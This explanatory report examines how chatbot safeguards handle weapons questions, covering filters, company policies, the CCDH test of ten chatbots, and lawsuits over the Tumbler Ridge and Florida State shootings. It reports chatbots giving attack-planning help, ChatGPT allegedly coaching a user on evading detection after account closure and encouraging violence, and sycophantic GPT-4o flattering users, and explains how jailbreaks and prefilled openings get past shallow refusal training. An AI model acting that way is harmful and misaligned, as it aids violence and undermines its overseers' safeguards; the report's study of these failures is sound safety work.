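# Filtering weapons advice from chatbot answers across languages and phrasings

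## What counts as harmful weapons content, and what stands between it and the user?

A chatbot is a program that answers written requests in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. That text includes books, news reports, manuals and internet forums that discuss weapons, so the model learns about weapons too. Weapons advice is information in an answer that helps someone choose, get, make or use a weapon to hurt people. Developers try to keep it out of answers by training the model to decline, and many add a filter, a separate check that reads the request, the answer or both and can block the answer.

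The definition of harmful weapons content depends on purpose, which requests often leave out. Most people who ask about weapons want to hunt, write, study, collect or follow the news, and their questions can match an attacker's word for word.

### From request to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. No step in this loop checks a rule about weapons. A safeguard therefore has to change the probabilities, change the text the model starts from, or block text before it reaches the model or the user.

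The earliest step developers can take is to remove documents from the training data so that the model never learns what they contain. This works better for a narrow body of specialist knowledge than for facts about guns, which are common in sports writing, fiction, law and journalism.

The next safeguard is refusal training, in which developers take a model that only continues text and train it to be helpful and to decline harmful requests. The knowledge stays in the model, but the training makes the model less likely to reveal it. Developers can also train a version only to be helpful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, used such a "helpful-only" model to write harmful sample texts for training filters.

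A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a question it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a subject, so anyone who has one effectively has a model without safeguards. With only its refusal training, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of the jailbreak attempts that Sharma and colleagues had set aside for automated tests on chemical weapons. With filters added on the request and the answer, the figure rose above 95%.

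After training, the company that runs the chatbot can add system instructions before the conversation, giving the model a role or ruling out subjects. The model processes these instructions as more text to continue from, so they change how likely it is to give a particular answer but cannot enforce anything.

A request filter runs before the chatbot starts its answer. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, describes two such filters that anyone can download. Both are guard models, which are language models trained to label text safe or unsafe. They return a verdict and a category of harm, and the application around them then blocks the request, sends it to a larger model, logs it or passes it to a human reviewer. A request filter adds little delay when it blocks early, but its verdict is based on the request alone.

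A filter on the answer can check what the model wrote. Chatbots usually display an answer while still producing it, so the answer filter that Sharma and colleagues built rescores the answer at every token and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold. By then, some text has already reached the screen. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, harmful content got out before the cut-off in 1.17% of cases.

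An answer read by itself can also be ambiguous. "The second one would work better" could be harmless or dangerous, depending on the question. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the documentation for its guard model Llama Guard 4, says the model should be given only the request when checking a request, but both the request and the chatbot's reply when checking a reply, because the request supplies the context. An exchange classifier is a filter that evaluates an answer together with the request that produced it.

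The last safeguard applies to accounts and can take in many conversations. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* provides for warnings, limits, suspension and termination when the company suspects a breach. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also provide for loss of access and allow appeals. Google looks for misuse with automated systems and human review, according to the help page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Such review can come too late to stop the answer that prompted it, but it can stop the next one. Anthropic also says that a real-time block does not by itself mean a user has broken the policy, so its filters may block more than its rules forbid.

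Not every user encounters all of these layers. Someone who runs an open model at home faces only any safeguards the developer added in training, unless they install a filter themselves.

### Chemical weapons and guns

CBRN weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Conventional weapons are guns, knives and ordinary explosives. Developers can list forbidden CBRN topics and block nearly everything on the list, since few people outside specialist work need the details.

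The rules that Sharma and colleagues publish for their chemical-weapons filter cover the acquisition, production, formulation, and weaponization and delivery of Schedule 1 chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty banning these arms, defines that category. A further rule covers ways around export controls and supplier checks, and also applies to the treaty's Schedule 2 chemicals. Because governments had already drawn up these schedules, the developers did not have to decide from scratch which substances matter.

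A much longer list sets out what the filter should let through, including the chemistry of medicines, cooking, cleaning products and school laboratories, as well as very basic or vague information about chemical weapons. It also has a column of plainly harmful subjects unrelated to chemical weapons, such as building a gun, creating a bomb and planning a school shooting. Sharma and colleagues wanted the filter to learn one boundary precisely, so they trained it to treat everything beyond it as out of scope. Adding examples from the permitted list improved the filter's resistance to jailbreaks by more than 40%.

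This filter therefore allows requests for help with a shooting by design. The model's refusal training and any other filters the company runs still apply. But the 95% result is for chemical weapons and can't be extended to guns.

*HaloGuard 1.0* uses a much broader list, with 29 harmful policies in 12 clusters. One cluster covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. "Weapons and firearms" is in another cluster, regulated goods and illicit activity, with illegal drugs, human trafficking and property crime. Violence and terrorism are in a third.

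The HaloGuard list puts CBRN in the "critical" risk tier, with zero tolerance and a narrow harmless boundary, so few nearby questions count as innocent. Weapons are one tier down at "high", with near-zero tolerance and a "meaningful" boundary. The tiers determine the mix of training examples, but the verdict a user gets is still either safe or unsafe. The list also records whether a filter needs training on figures of speech. It does for violence, because people use phrases like "killing it in the market", but not for CBRN.

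A list of topics is not enough to separate harmful questions about conventional weapons from harmless ones. For example, a hunter might ask how far a common hunting rifle shoots accurately to avoid wounding an animal, a novelist to get a scene right, and an attacker to plan a shooting. All three want the same fact, which any gun shop would supply. Blocking the topic fails the hunter and the novelist, while allowing it helps the attacker. HaloGuard's developers try to address this by training on pairs of requests that share a vocabulary but differ in intent. That can work when the text gives some sign of intent, but a bare question gives none.

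The number of answers an attacker needs also separates the two groups. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the point with a simple model of a scientific process in which every step has to succeed. They assume a 95% chance of success per step for someone with an unguarded model. For someone facing the filters they assume a 60% chance of getting full detail at each step and a 40% chance of getting half the detail, which cuts success at that step to 50%. The chance per step is then

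0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

The unguarded user finishes all fifty steps about 8% of the time (0.95 to the fiftieth power), and the guarded user about twice in a million attempts. Sharma and colleagues put the reduction at five orders of magnitude, and they stress that the model is an illustration that makes several simplifying assumptions, such as that the steps are independent.

By the same formula, the filter lowers success on a single-step task only from 95% to 77%. Someone who wants to know which of two weapons to carry needs one answer. A filter that lets some harmful answers through may seriously hinder a long CBRN project but hardly hinder that person. Universal jailbreaks, which Sharma and colleagues chose as their target, are also a less useful measure for conventional weapons, because a jailbreak that works once may be enough.

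### What the companies forbid

Companies publish two sorts of rules on these subjects. A usage policy tells people what they may do with a product, and a model behaviour policy sets out what the model should produce. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, uses politeness to illustrate the difference. Many developers train their models to be polite but do not forbid users from generating rude text. A ban in a usage policy gives a company grounds to close an account, but it does not make the model refuse a request or a filter block the answer.

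OpenAI's usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE", where the E stands for explosives. Separate lines prohibit terrorism or violence, and illicit goods.

Anthropic's section "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons" covers making, modifying and testing weapons and explosives, buying or selling weapons illegally, and getting around licensing or export controls. CBRN weapons and explosive devices share an entry with a wider ban that includes acquiring, operating and planning to deploy them. The section does not name guns or firearms. It also does not cover lawful purchases, so advice on choosing a legal gun for an attack would fall under a different section, which bars users from facilitating any act of violence.

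Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans facilitating violence, violent extremism and access to illegal or regulated goods, but does not use the word "weapons". It allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Google's *policy guidelines* for the Gemini app are more direct, listing "guides for building weapons" as an example of output to avoid.

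Of the four companies, only Meta names guns. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 forbids uses related to "Guns and illegal weapons (including weapon development)" that present a risk of death or bodily harm. The policy applies to people who use Llama 3, which is a separate product from Meta's own chatbot.

On 3 December 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a coalition of American state and local prosecutors, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to ask for five safeguards. The group complained that OpenAI's policies do not specifically mention firearms and only vaguely prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use", according to *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

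The complaint is correct that neither "firearm" nor "gun" appears in OpenAI's usage policies, but its second half is weaker. The quotation in the news story stops just before the words "including conventional weapons", and a gun is a conventional weapon on any ordinary reading, so OpenAI's rule covers firearms without naming them. The prosecutors could still fairly object that users and the people who build filters cannot tell from a short general ban which questions about guns are acceptable.

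### Where the hazard lists put guns

Filters and their tests rely on lists of hazard categories, which affect what a filter catches more directly than a usage policy does. An influential list comes from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops standard tests for AI systems. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) defines "indiscriminate weapons" as CBRN weapons plus high-yield explosives. It puts trade in "illegal, highly regulated or unregistered items" under non-violent crimes. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) present the next version as an industry standard. That version has 12 categories and again keeps indiscriminate weapons separate from violent and non-violent crimes.

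Llama Guard 4 uses similar categories and specifies where guns belong. Meta's descriptions list "producing unlicensed firearms" as an example of a non-violent crime, alongside fraud, burglary and hacking. The indiscriminate weapons category covers CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives such as cluster munitions. Help with a murder falls under violent crimes, whatever the weapon. A request about a gun can therefore fall under non-violent crimes, violent crimes, or neither if it concerns a legal gun and mentions no plan to hurt anyone.

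A filter's score on "indiscriminate weapons" measures how well it handles CBRN weapons and large explosives. A score on "non-violent crimes" combines a few questions about guns with many about theft and fraud, so a filter could do badly on the gun questions without much effect on the total. HaloGuard has a separate policy for weapons and firearms, which lets its developers count those errors separately. Developers who use Llama Guard can rewrite its category descriptions to add a category for guns, but they would then have to test whether the guard model applies it well.

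### Counting a filter's mistakes

Three measures describe how often a filter misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones. In the invented counts below, 10,000 requests reach a filter and 100 of them are harmful.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%.

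More than two thirds of the flagged requests in the table are harmless, even with a false positive rate of only 2%, because harmless requests are so much more common. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, the same filter would catch 9 of them and flag about 200 harmless ones, and precision would drop to about 4%. If half were harmful, precision would be near 98%. Recall and the false positive rate would stay the same in both cases. Precision measured on a test set full of harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary use.

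The false positive rate has a weakness too, since it depends on which harmless items the testers choose. Sharma and colleagues tested chemical-weapons filters that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on ordinary traffic to Claude. On 1,000 real chatbot conversations about chemistry, the filters blocked 3.4% that the model itself had not refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the errors on hard questions mainly to the filters' limited capability in advanced chemistry, and larger filters generally made fewer of these errors.

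## How often do chatbots give weapons advice to people who signal violence?

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that investigates and campaigns against harm online, published *Killer Apps*, a test of ten popular chatbots. CCDH researchers and CNN journalists posed as teenage boys planning attacks and asked the chatbots for help. About 75% of the answers assisted them, and 12% discouraged them. The test covered guns, knives and bombs, so its results do not apply to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

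Lawsuits over two shootings, at Florida State University in 2025 and in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in 2026, provide a second kind of evidence. They concern what a chatbot told real attackers, but the public knows those conversations mostly from excerpts chosen by one side.

### The CCDH and CNN test

The researchers created accounts as 13-year-old boys and ran 18 scenarios between November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The accounts were in the United States and Ireland, according to notes by Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union programme, on a CCDH talk. The scenarios included school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations of politicians, and bombings of political parties and synagogues.

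In each test the user first showed an interest in violence and then asked about places to target and weapons to use. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, a trade magazine article, reports that the researchers planted clues to a motive, such as racist or antisemitic remarks or the vocabulary of incels. Incels are an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. The clues gave the chatbots signs of intent that a question about a rifle lacks on its own.

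The test also used the products that the public uses, so each answer reflected the combined effect of whatever refusal training, system instructions and filters the company had in place. The results cannot show which of these layers failed.

The researchers collected 720 responses. The table combines the ChatGPT figure from the test with CCDH's key findings, which the blog Collecting My Thoughts reproduces in *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*.

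| Chatbot | Responses that assisted | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | |
| Meta AI | 97% | |
| ChatGPT | 61% | occasionally discouraged violence |
| DeepSeek | more than half | occasionally discouraged violence |
| Character.AI | more than half | encouraged violence in 7 cases |
| Gemini, Copilot, Replika | more than half | |
| Snapchat My AI | less than half | refused in 54% |
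| Claude | less than half | refused in 68%, discouraged in 76% |

The chatbots differed widely in how often they discouraged violence. Claude did so in 76% of its responses. If each of the ten chatbots gave 72 of the 720 responses, Claude gave about 55 of the roughly 86 that discouraged violence. The other nine together gave about 31, or 5% of their 648 responses.

My AI refused 54% of the time and Claude 68%, so they can have assisted in at most 46% and 32% of their responses. For the average across all ten chatbots to reach 75%, the five without a published percentage in the table must have assisted in roughly 83% of responses or more, on average.

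The test's key findings were that eight of the ten chatbots assisted in over half of their responses and that the other two, Claude and My AI, usually refused. Claude did not refuse in about a third of its responses, and My AI did not in nearly half. CCDH's own summary of the evidence was less precise. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, testified to the New York City Council in October 2026, and that the group summarized the evidence by saying 8 in 10 chatbots "helped plan violent attacks", which suggests that the other two never helped.

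### What counted as help

CCDH's slides, also from Better Internet for Kids (2026), list three kinds of "actionable information" that the chatbots gave: where to buy weapons near a given place, which weapons are best for mass harm, and maps and layouts of schools and political offices. Only the first two are weapons advice. The published percentages combine all three, so the 75% is a rate of help with planning violence, and the rate for weapons advice alone could be higher or lower.

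The three also differ in how much they help an attacker. A campus map is often on the school's website, while comparing weapons for a stated purpose takes some knowledge. In the report's introduction, Ahmed argues that such requests "should have prompted an immediate and total refusal". That standard is reasonable when a user has just shown an interest in killing people, but it counts a public map and advice on a gun equally as failures, so the number of failures does not measure how dangerous the answers were.

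A response can also fall into more than one category. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of responses but refused in only 68%, so in at least 8% it discouraged the user without refusing. Some of those answers may have combined help with a warning. CCDH reports a clear case from Copilot, which opened with a remark about needing to be careful and then gave detailed advice about rifles.

The key findings do not compare these answers with answers to the same questions from users who had shown no interest in violence. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the warning signs affected the chatbots. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about rifles for 61% of apparent attackers. If it answers every hunter who asks the same question, the signs are affecting its answers, though far too weakly. If it answers only 61% of hunters, the signs have no effect, and it is also refusing many hunters.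 A chatbot could also get a perfect score on this test by refusing every question about weapons, which would make it useless to most people who ask.

The findings also include no breakdown by language. English-language press reports quote the answers in English, and the Irish accounts did not require any other language. The 75% figure therefore does not show how chatbots respond in Khmer or Yoruba.

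### How much 72 responses can show

Gizmodo called the findings "limited in their scope and statistical rigor" but "eyebrow-raising at the very least". Both descriptions are fair, and readers can judge from the sample size which conclusions are safe.

An even split gives 72 responses per chatbot, an average of four for each scenario. For a measured share *p* from *n* independent responses, the usual 95% margin of error is

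1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

ChatGPT's 61% is based on 72 responses, four to each of 18 scenarios. If all the responses were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. But a chatbot that refuses one request about a school shooting is more likely to refuse the next, because the same warning signs are still in the conversation. If the four responses to each scenario always agreed, the 72 responses would provide no more information than 18, and the margin would be about 23 points. The real margin lies between those two values.

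Perplexity assisted every time and Claude in at most 32% of responses, a difference too large for chance to explain. The order in the middle of the table is less certain. ChatGPT's rate of 61% may be only 15 points above My AI's, and a gap of that size could arise by chance even with 72 independent responses from each.

The count of eight in ten is fragile too, because it depends on whether each chatbot helped more than half the time. My AI refused about 39 times out of 72. If all its other responses counted as help, four more helpful responses would have raised the count to nine in ten. Eight fewer helpful responses from ChatGPT would have lowered it to seven in ten.

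A share of responses can also understate the risk from a whole conversation. Suppose that Claude's 32% were all assistance and that its four responses in a scenario were independent. The chance of at least one helpful answer would then be

1 − 0.68⁴ ≈ 0.79,

or 79% of scenarios. If the four always agreed, it would be 32%. The difference matters for conventional weapons, where an attacker may need only one answer.

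These calculations account only for random variation within CCDH's own scenarios. CCDH invented those scenarios, and nobody knows how closely they resemble what people with violent intentions type. Some attackers may reveal more or less about their intentions than the invented boys do. The average also gives Replika the same weight as ChatGPT, although far more people use ChatGPT, so an average weighted by use would be closer to ChatGPT's 61%.

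### The companies' replies and later tests

OpenAI called the study "flawed and misleading", and makers of the chatbots said they had changed their products since the tests. They may well have, since companies update chatbots often and the tests were at least two months old when CCDH published them. Later improvements would not make the original results wrong, and measuring any improvement would require a new test with the same scenarios.

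The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) also has an interest in the result. It uses the findings to recruit supporters for its petition, *AI companies must stop putting people at risk*, in which it says too many companies are "choosing speed and profit over safety". CCDH therefore has reason to prefer a broad definition of help and a simple headline, and the companies have reason to dismiss both, so the chatbots' responses matter more than either side's description of them.

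Ahmed's testimony in October 2026 still relied on the figure from late 2025. CCDH also told the council that its own tests had found worse results from a new model that OpenAI claimed was safer. The group's slides include a comparison that fits this description: 53% of responses from GPT-5 contained harmful content, against 43% from GPT-4. This is a reason not to assume that newer models are safer, but the prompts concerned self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, so the comparison doesn't measure how often chatbots give weapons advice.

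Two later projects tested different things. In May 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Despite initial refusals, all four gave information for hypothetical attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). In November the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand, presented a benchmark called Elevate. It measures the risk that 11 chatbots draw a user with a grievance towards violence, according to Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* That risk is separate from whether a chatbot answers questions about guns, so one that refuses them all could still score badly on Elevate.

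Neither project repeats the CCDH test, so neither can show whether the 75% has gone up or down for the models of late 2026.

### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. One victim's widow is suing OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and encouraged the shooting.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The widow argues that the amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

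Whether this case shows a chatbot helping someone who signaled violence depends on what the gunman revealed and when. If he disclosed a plan and ChatGPT kept helping, the case resembles the CCDH scenarios. If he asked only what a student or a gun owner might ask, his questions gave little sign of his intent. In the lawsuit, the widow alleges encouragement, which suggests the first reading, while OpenAI claims it could not have known, which suggests the second.

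Security Management mentions two further attacks from 2025. Investigators found that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and on evading the police. In May, a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three classmates after months of using a chatbot to work on a manifesto and a plan, according to an analysis from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology. These cases add to the evidence that attackers use chatbots to prepare, but they do not show how many of the requests the chatbots refused.

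### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then attacked the town's secondary school, where she killed five children and an educational assistant. She wounded 27 people in all before killing herself.

Both sides agree on part of what happened before the attack. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated safeguards flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence and sent it to human reviewers. The company closed the account but did not tell the police, because the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for doing so at the time. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) takes this from a letter that OpenAI sent to Canadian officials after the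 attack. Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through another account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police.

In this case, the account-level safeguard detected a dangerous user eight months before the attack, but closing her account did not stop her from using the chatbot.

Survivors and relatives of the victims have sued OpenAI and Altman, filing 37 claims by September 2026 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia has also sued OpenAI over its failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

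On 8 December 2026 the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint that quotes from the chat logs. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), a story by the Associated Press, sets out their main allegations:

- ChatGPT engaged with Van Rootselaar's fantasies of mass violence for more than a year.
- It gave her advice on firearms and on making an attack deadlier, and helped with a part for a weapon that she is believed to have used.
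- After she mentioned that OpenAI had closed her earlier account over violent content, it coached her on avoiding detection.
- It was still answering questions about school shootings on the day of the attack.
- OpenAI's own investigators urged the company to report her first account to the police, and it refused.

The first four allegations concern what ChatGPT wrote, so they can be checked against the chat logs. The last concerns decisions inside the company and needs other evidence. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI kept quiet to protect its reputation and valuation. OpenAI denies this and says Altman had no part in the decision.

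OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. It accuses the plaintiffs of "selectively quot[ing] and characteriz[ing]" the conversations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). By the company's count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also points to more than 10,000 messages that mention neither the school nor any plaintiff. It argues that, unlike a psychotherapist, it had no legal duty to warn the police.

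The two accounts can both be true, because the plaintiffs quote answers in which ChatGPT helped and OpenAI counts answers in which it did not. Calculating how often ChatGPT refused also requires the number of dangerous requests it answered. With 1,800 refusals, the refusal rate would be 90% if ChatGPT had answered 200 such requests and 50% if it had answered 1,800. Even a high rate can allow harm when someone keeps trying. A chatbot that refused 99% of 2,000 dangerous requests would still answer 20.

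The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025 made it easier for Van Rootselaar to get violent content. OpenAI replies that after a series of safer answers, she complained about the new version and wrote that she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to the company. That would be evidence that the newer safeguards had some effect on her. But a 90% drop leaves some use, so ChatGPT could still have been answering her on the day of the attack, as alleged. If she did move to another product, the ChatGPT logs would also be an incomplete record of her chatbot use.

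How much the logs prove will depend on the parts that are still not public. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to seal the quoted conversations as a whole, but the parties still have to argue over the complete logs. Bot Mutiny notes, citing the news site TechCrunch, that OpenAI's defence does not necessarily deny what the chatbot did. Quotations can establish that certain words appeared on the screen, but readers need the surrounding messages to judge whether ChatGPT had been refusing until then and whether it had reason to take a request as fiction.

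The judge allowed the parties to black out specific guidance on making explosives or other weapons. This suggests the filings contain such guidance, though the order as reported does not show whether the chatbot or the user wrote it. The court has not ruled on whether OpenAI is liable, and a hearing on the motion to dismiss is set for 11 February 2027.

### Why neither kind of evidence gives a rate or proves an effect

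The CCDH test started from a user who had already signalled violence, so it can estimate how chatbots respond to such users but not how many there are. Measuring how common the advice is would require knowing how many people signal violence to a chatbot, how many of them then ask about weapons, and how many get an answer. The chatbot companies have the conversations needed to count them.

The court cases involve people who carried out an attack, and their conversations became public because of the attack. Nobody sues over a conversation in which a chatbot refused and the user gave up the idea, or one in which the user got the advice and never acted on it. A collection of lawsuits will therefore contain many answers that look disastrous, regardless of how often chatbots give such answers overall.

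Finding weapons advice in an attacker's chatbot logs does not prove that the advice mattered. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people signal violence to chatbots in a year, 75% of them get advice, and 20 of the 100,000 later carry out an attack. Even if the advice had no effect, about 15 of the 20 attackers would have it in their logs, because most people who asked received it. To show an effect, researchers would have to find that people who got advice attacked more often than similar people who did not, or that their attacks killed more people. With so few attacks, even a real effect would be hard to detect.

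A chatbot's effect in a single case depends on what the attacker would have done without it. Van Rootselaar may have had other sources. US prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy in the attack, alleging that she chatted with Van Rootselaar for months and gave her advice. Much information about guns is also easy to find online. But a chatbot can fit general information to one person's plan and answer follow-up questions at any hour. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT also told Van Rootselaar that killing enough people would make her famous. Such encouragement could influence an attacker even if every fact about weapons was available elsewhere.

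## Why does a model trained to refuse still give the advice?

Refusal training works well when someone asks bluntly for help with a crime. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models word their refusals, found that models did not comply with 95% of requests about violent crimes. Across all kinds of harm, they complied fully with 17% of requests and partially with 4%. The combined rate ranged from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for a version of Qwen3-32B.

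The chatbots in the CCDH test assisted far more often, even though their users had shown an interest in violence. This was partly because many of the testers' questions would have looked ordinary on their own. Disguised wording can also defeat refusal training, but the causes below apply even when the wording isn't disguised.

### The knowledge stays in the model

Refusal training makes a model less likely to reveal what it knows about weapons, but doesn't remove the knowledge. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how far into an answer that change reaches. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two open models, each in a base version without refusal training and an aligned version with it. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, and the aligned version never did. For Gemma-7B, the rates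 were 85.4% and 2.1%.

Nearly all the refusals began the same way. Aligned Llama opened 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the base models' answers with a refusal phrase, the rate of harmful answers fell to as low as 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma, though neither had been trained to refuse. An answer that starts with a refusal usually continues as one, so a model can become much safer by learning a few opening words.

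Qi and colleagues then checked whether the aligned models relied on this shortcut. At each position in a harmful answer, they compared the two versions' probabilities for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ *p*(*w*) × log(*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)).

Here *p*(*w*) is the probability the aligned version gives token *w*, *q*(*w*) is the probability the base version gives it, and the sum runs over every possible token. D is zero where the versions agree. D was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so refusal training had barely changed the later parts of a harmful answer. Once such an answer had begun, the aligned models' chance of continuing it rose from near zero to over 50%.

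This pattern comes from how developers train models. People who write sample answers don't write ones that give half the harmful information and then refuse. Later, when developers train the model on its own answers, it nearly always opens with a refusal, so it rarely produces the harmful continuation that the training would penalise.

Researchers have since tried to extend refusal training beyond the first words of an answer. Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal, which made the model more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged method that suppresses unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard training, including well past the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of harm grow clearer as a harmful answer goes on, and proposes using them to stop the answer.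 Current chatbots may therefore depend less on their first words than the models of 2024 did, although this training does not remove the underlying knowledge.

### Training that rewards agreement

An earlier account, *Jailbroken* (2023), traced the failures of refusal training to two causes. One is "competing objectives", where a model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to be safe. The other is "mismatched generalisation", where a model's abilities extend to situations that its safety training did not cover. The paper was about deliberate jailbreaks, but both causes can also affect how a model answers a plain question.

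OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case of competing objectives in GPT-4o. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An update in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the launch started.

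A simplified calculation shows how user ratings can change what a model learns. Suppose an answer's reward is its safety score plus a weight times its user rating. A cautious answer scores 0.9 for safety and 0.4 with users, while an agreeable one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.5, the cautious answer gets the higher reward, 1.10 to 0.95. With a weight of 1, the agreeable answer does, 1.4 to 1.3. The model can therefore learn the less safe answer even though the safety scores haven't changed.

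In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please the user. Its checks before the launch did not track sycophancy. The episode shows that the pressure to please users exists, but OpenAI published no results on weapons questions, so it is unclear how much weapons advice that pressure produces.

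Real conversations show chatbots agreeing with violent users. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, by their own or their families' account. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others. The chatbot discouraged violence after 16.7% of them and encouraged the thoughts after 33.3%. (One passage in the paper instead gives 17% as the share that encouraged or facilitated violence, so the higher figure needs some caution.)

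These users are not typical, since the researchers looked for people whose conversations had gone wrong. Encouraging someone is also different from giving weapons advice. The researchers can't use the logs to separate the effect of training for agreement from other causes, such as conversation length.

### Intent several turns back

Developers want chatbots to answer many questions about violence. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to allow neutral questions asked for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, while leaving out detailed instructions. A neutral question is harder to handle when it follows a threat. In the invented conversation below, each row compares a check that reads only the newest message with one that reads everything so far.

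| Turn | What the user writes, in outline | Newest message only | Whole conversation |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | A former colleague humiliated him and he wants to hurt the man | A wish to hurt someone, with no request for information | The same |
| 2 | Asks for help with a complaint to the company | An office task | A lawful way to pursue the grievance, and perhaps a sign of calming down |
| 3 | Asks when staff at that office usually go home | A question a courier might ask | A possible attempt to find out when the man can be reached |
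| 4 | Asks which of two legal weapons suits a beginner | A shopper's question | A choice of weapon by someone who has said whom he wants to hurt |
| 5 | Asks which one the chatbot would pick | A question with no clear subject | A request to settle that choice |

The single-message check is most likely to catch the threat at turn 1, before there is any weapons advice to withhold. By turn 4 there is advice to withhold, but the message no longer contains the threat. Blocking everyone who writes something like turn 1 would cut off many angry people who will never hurt anyone. The check of the whole conversation has the evidence it needs, but the result still depends on how much turn 2 counts in the user's favour. If the first three turns had been about a hunting course, turns 4 and 5 would deserve an answer.

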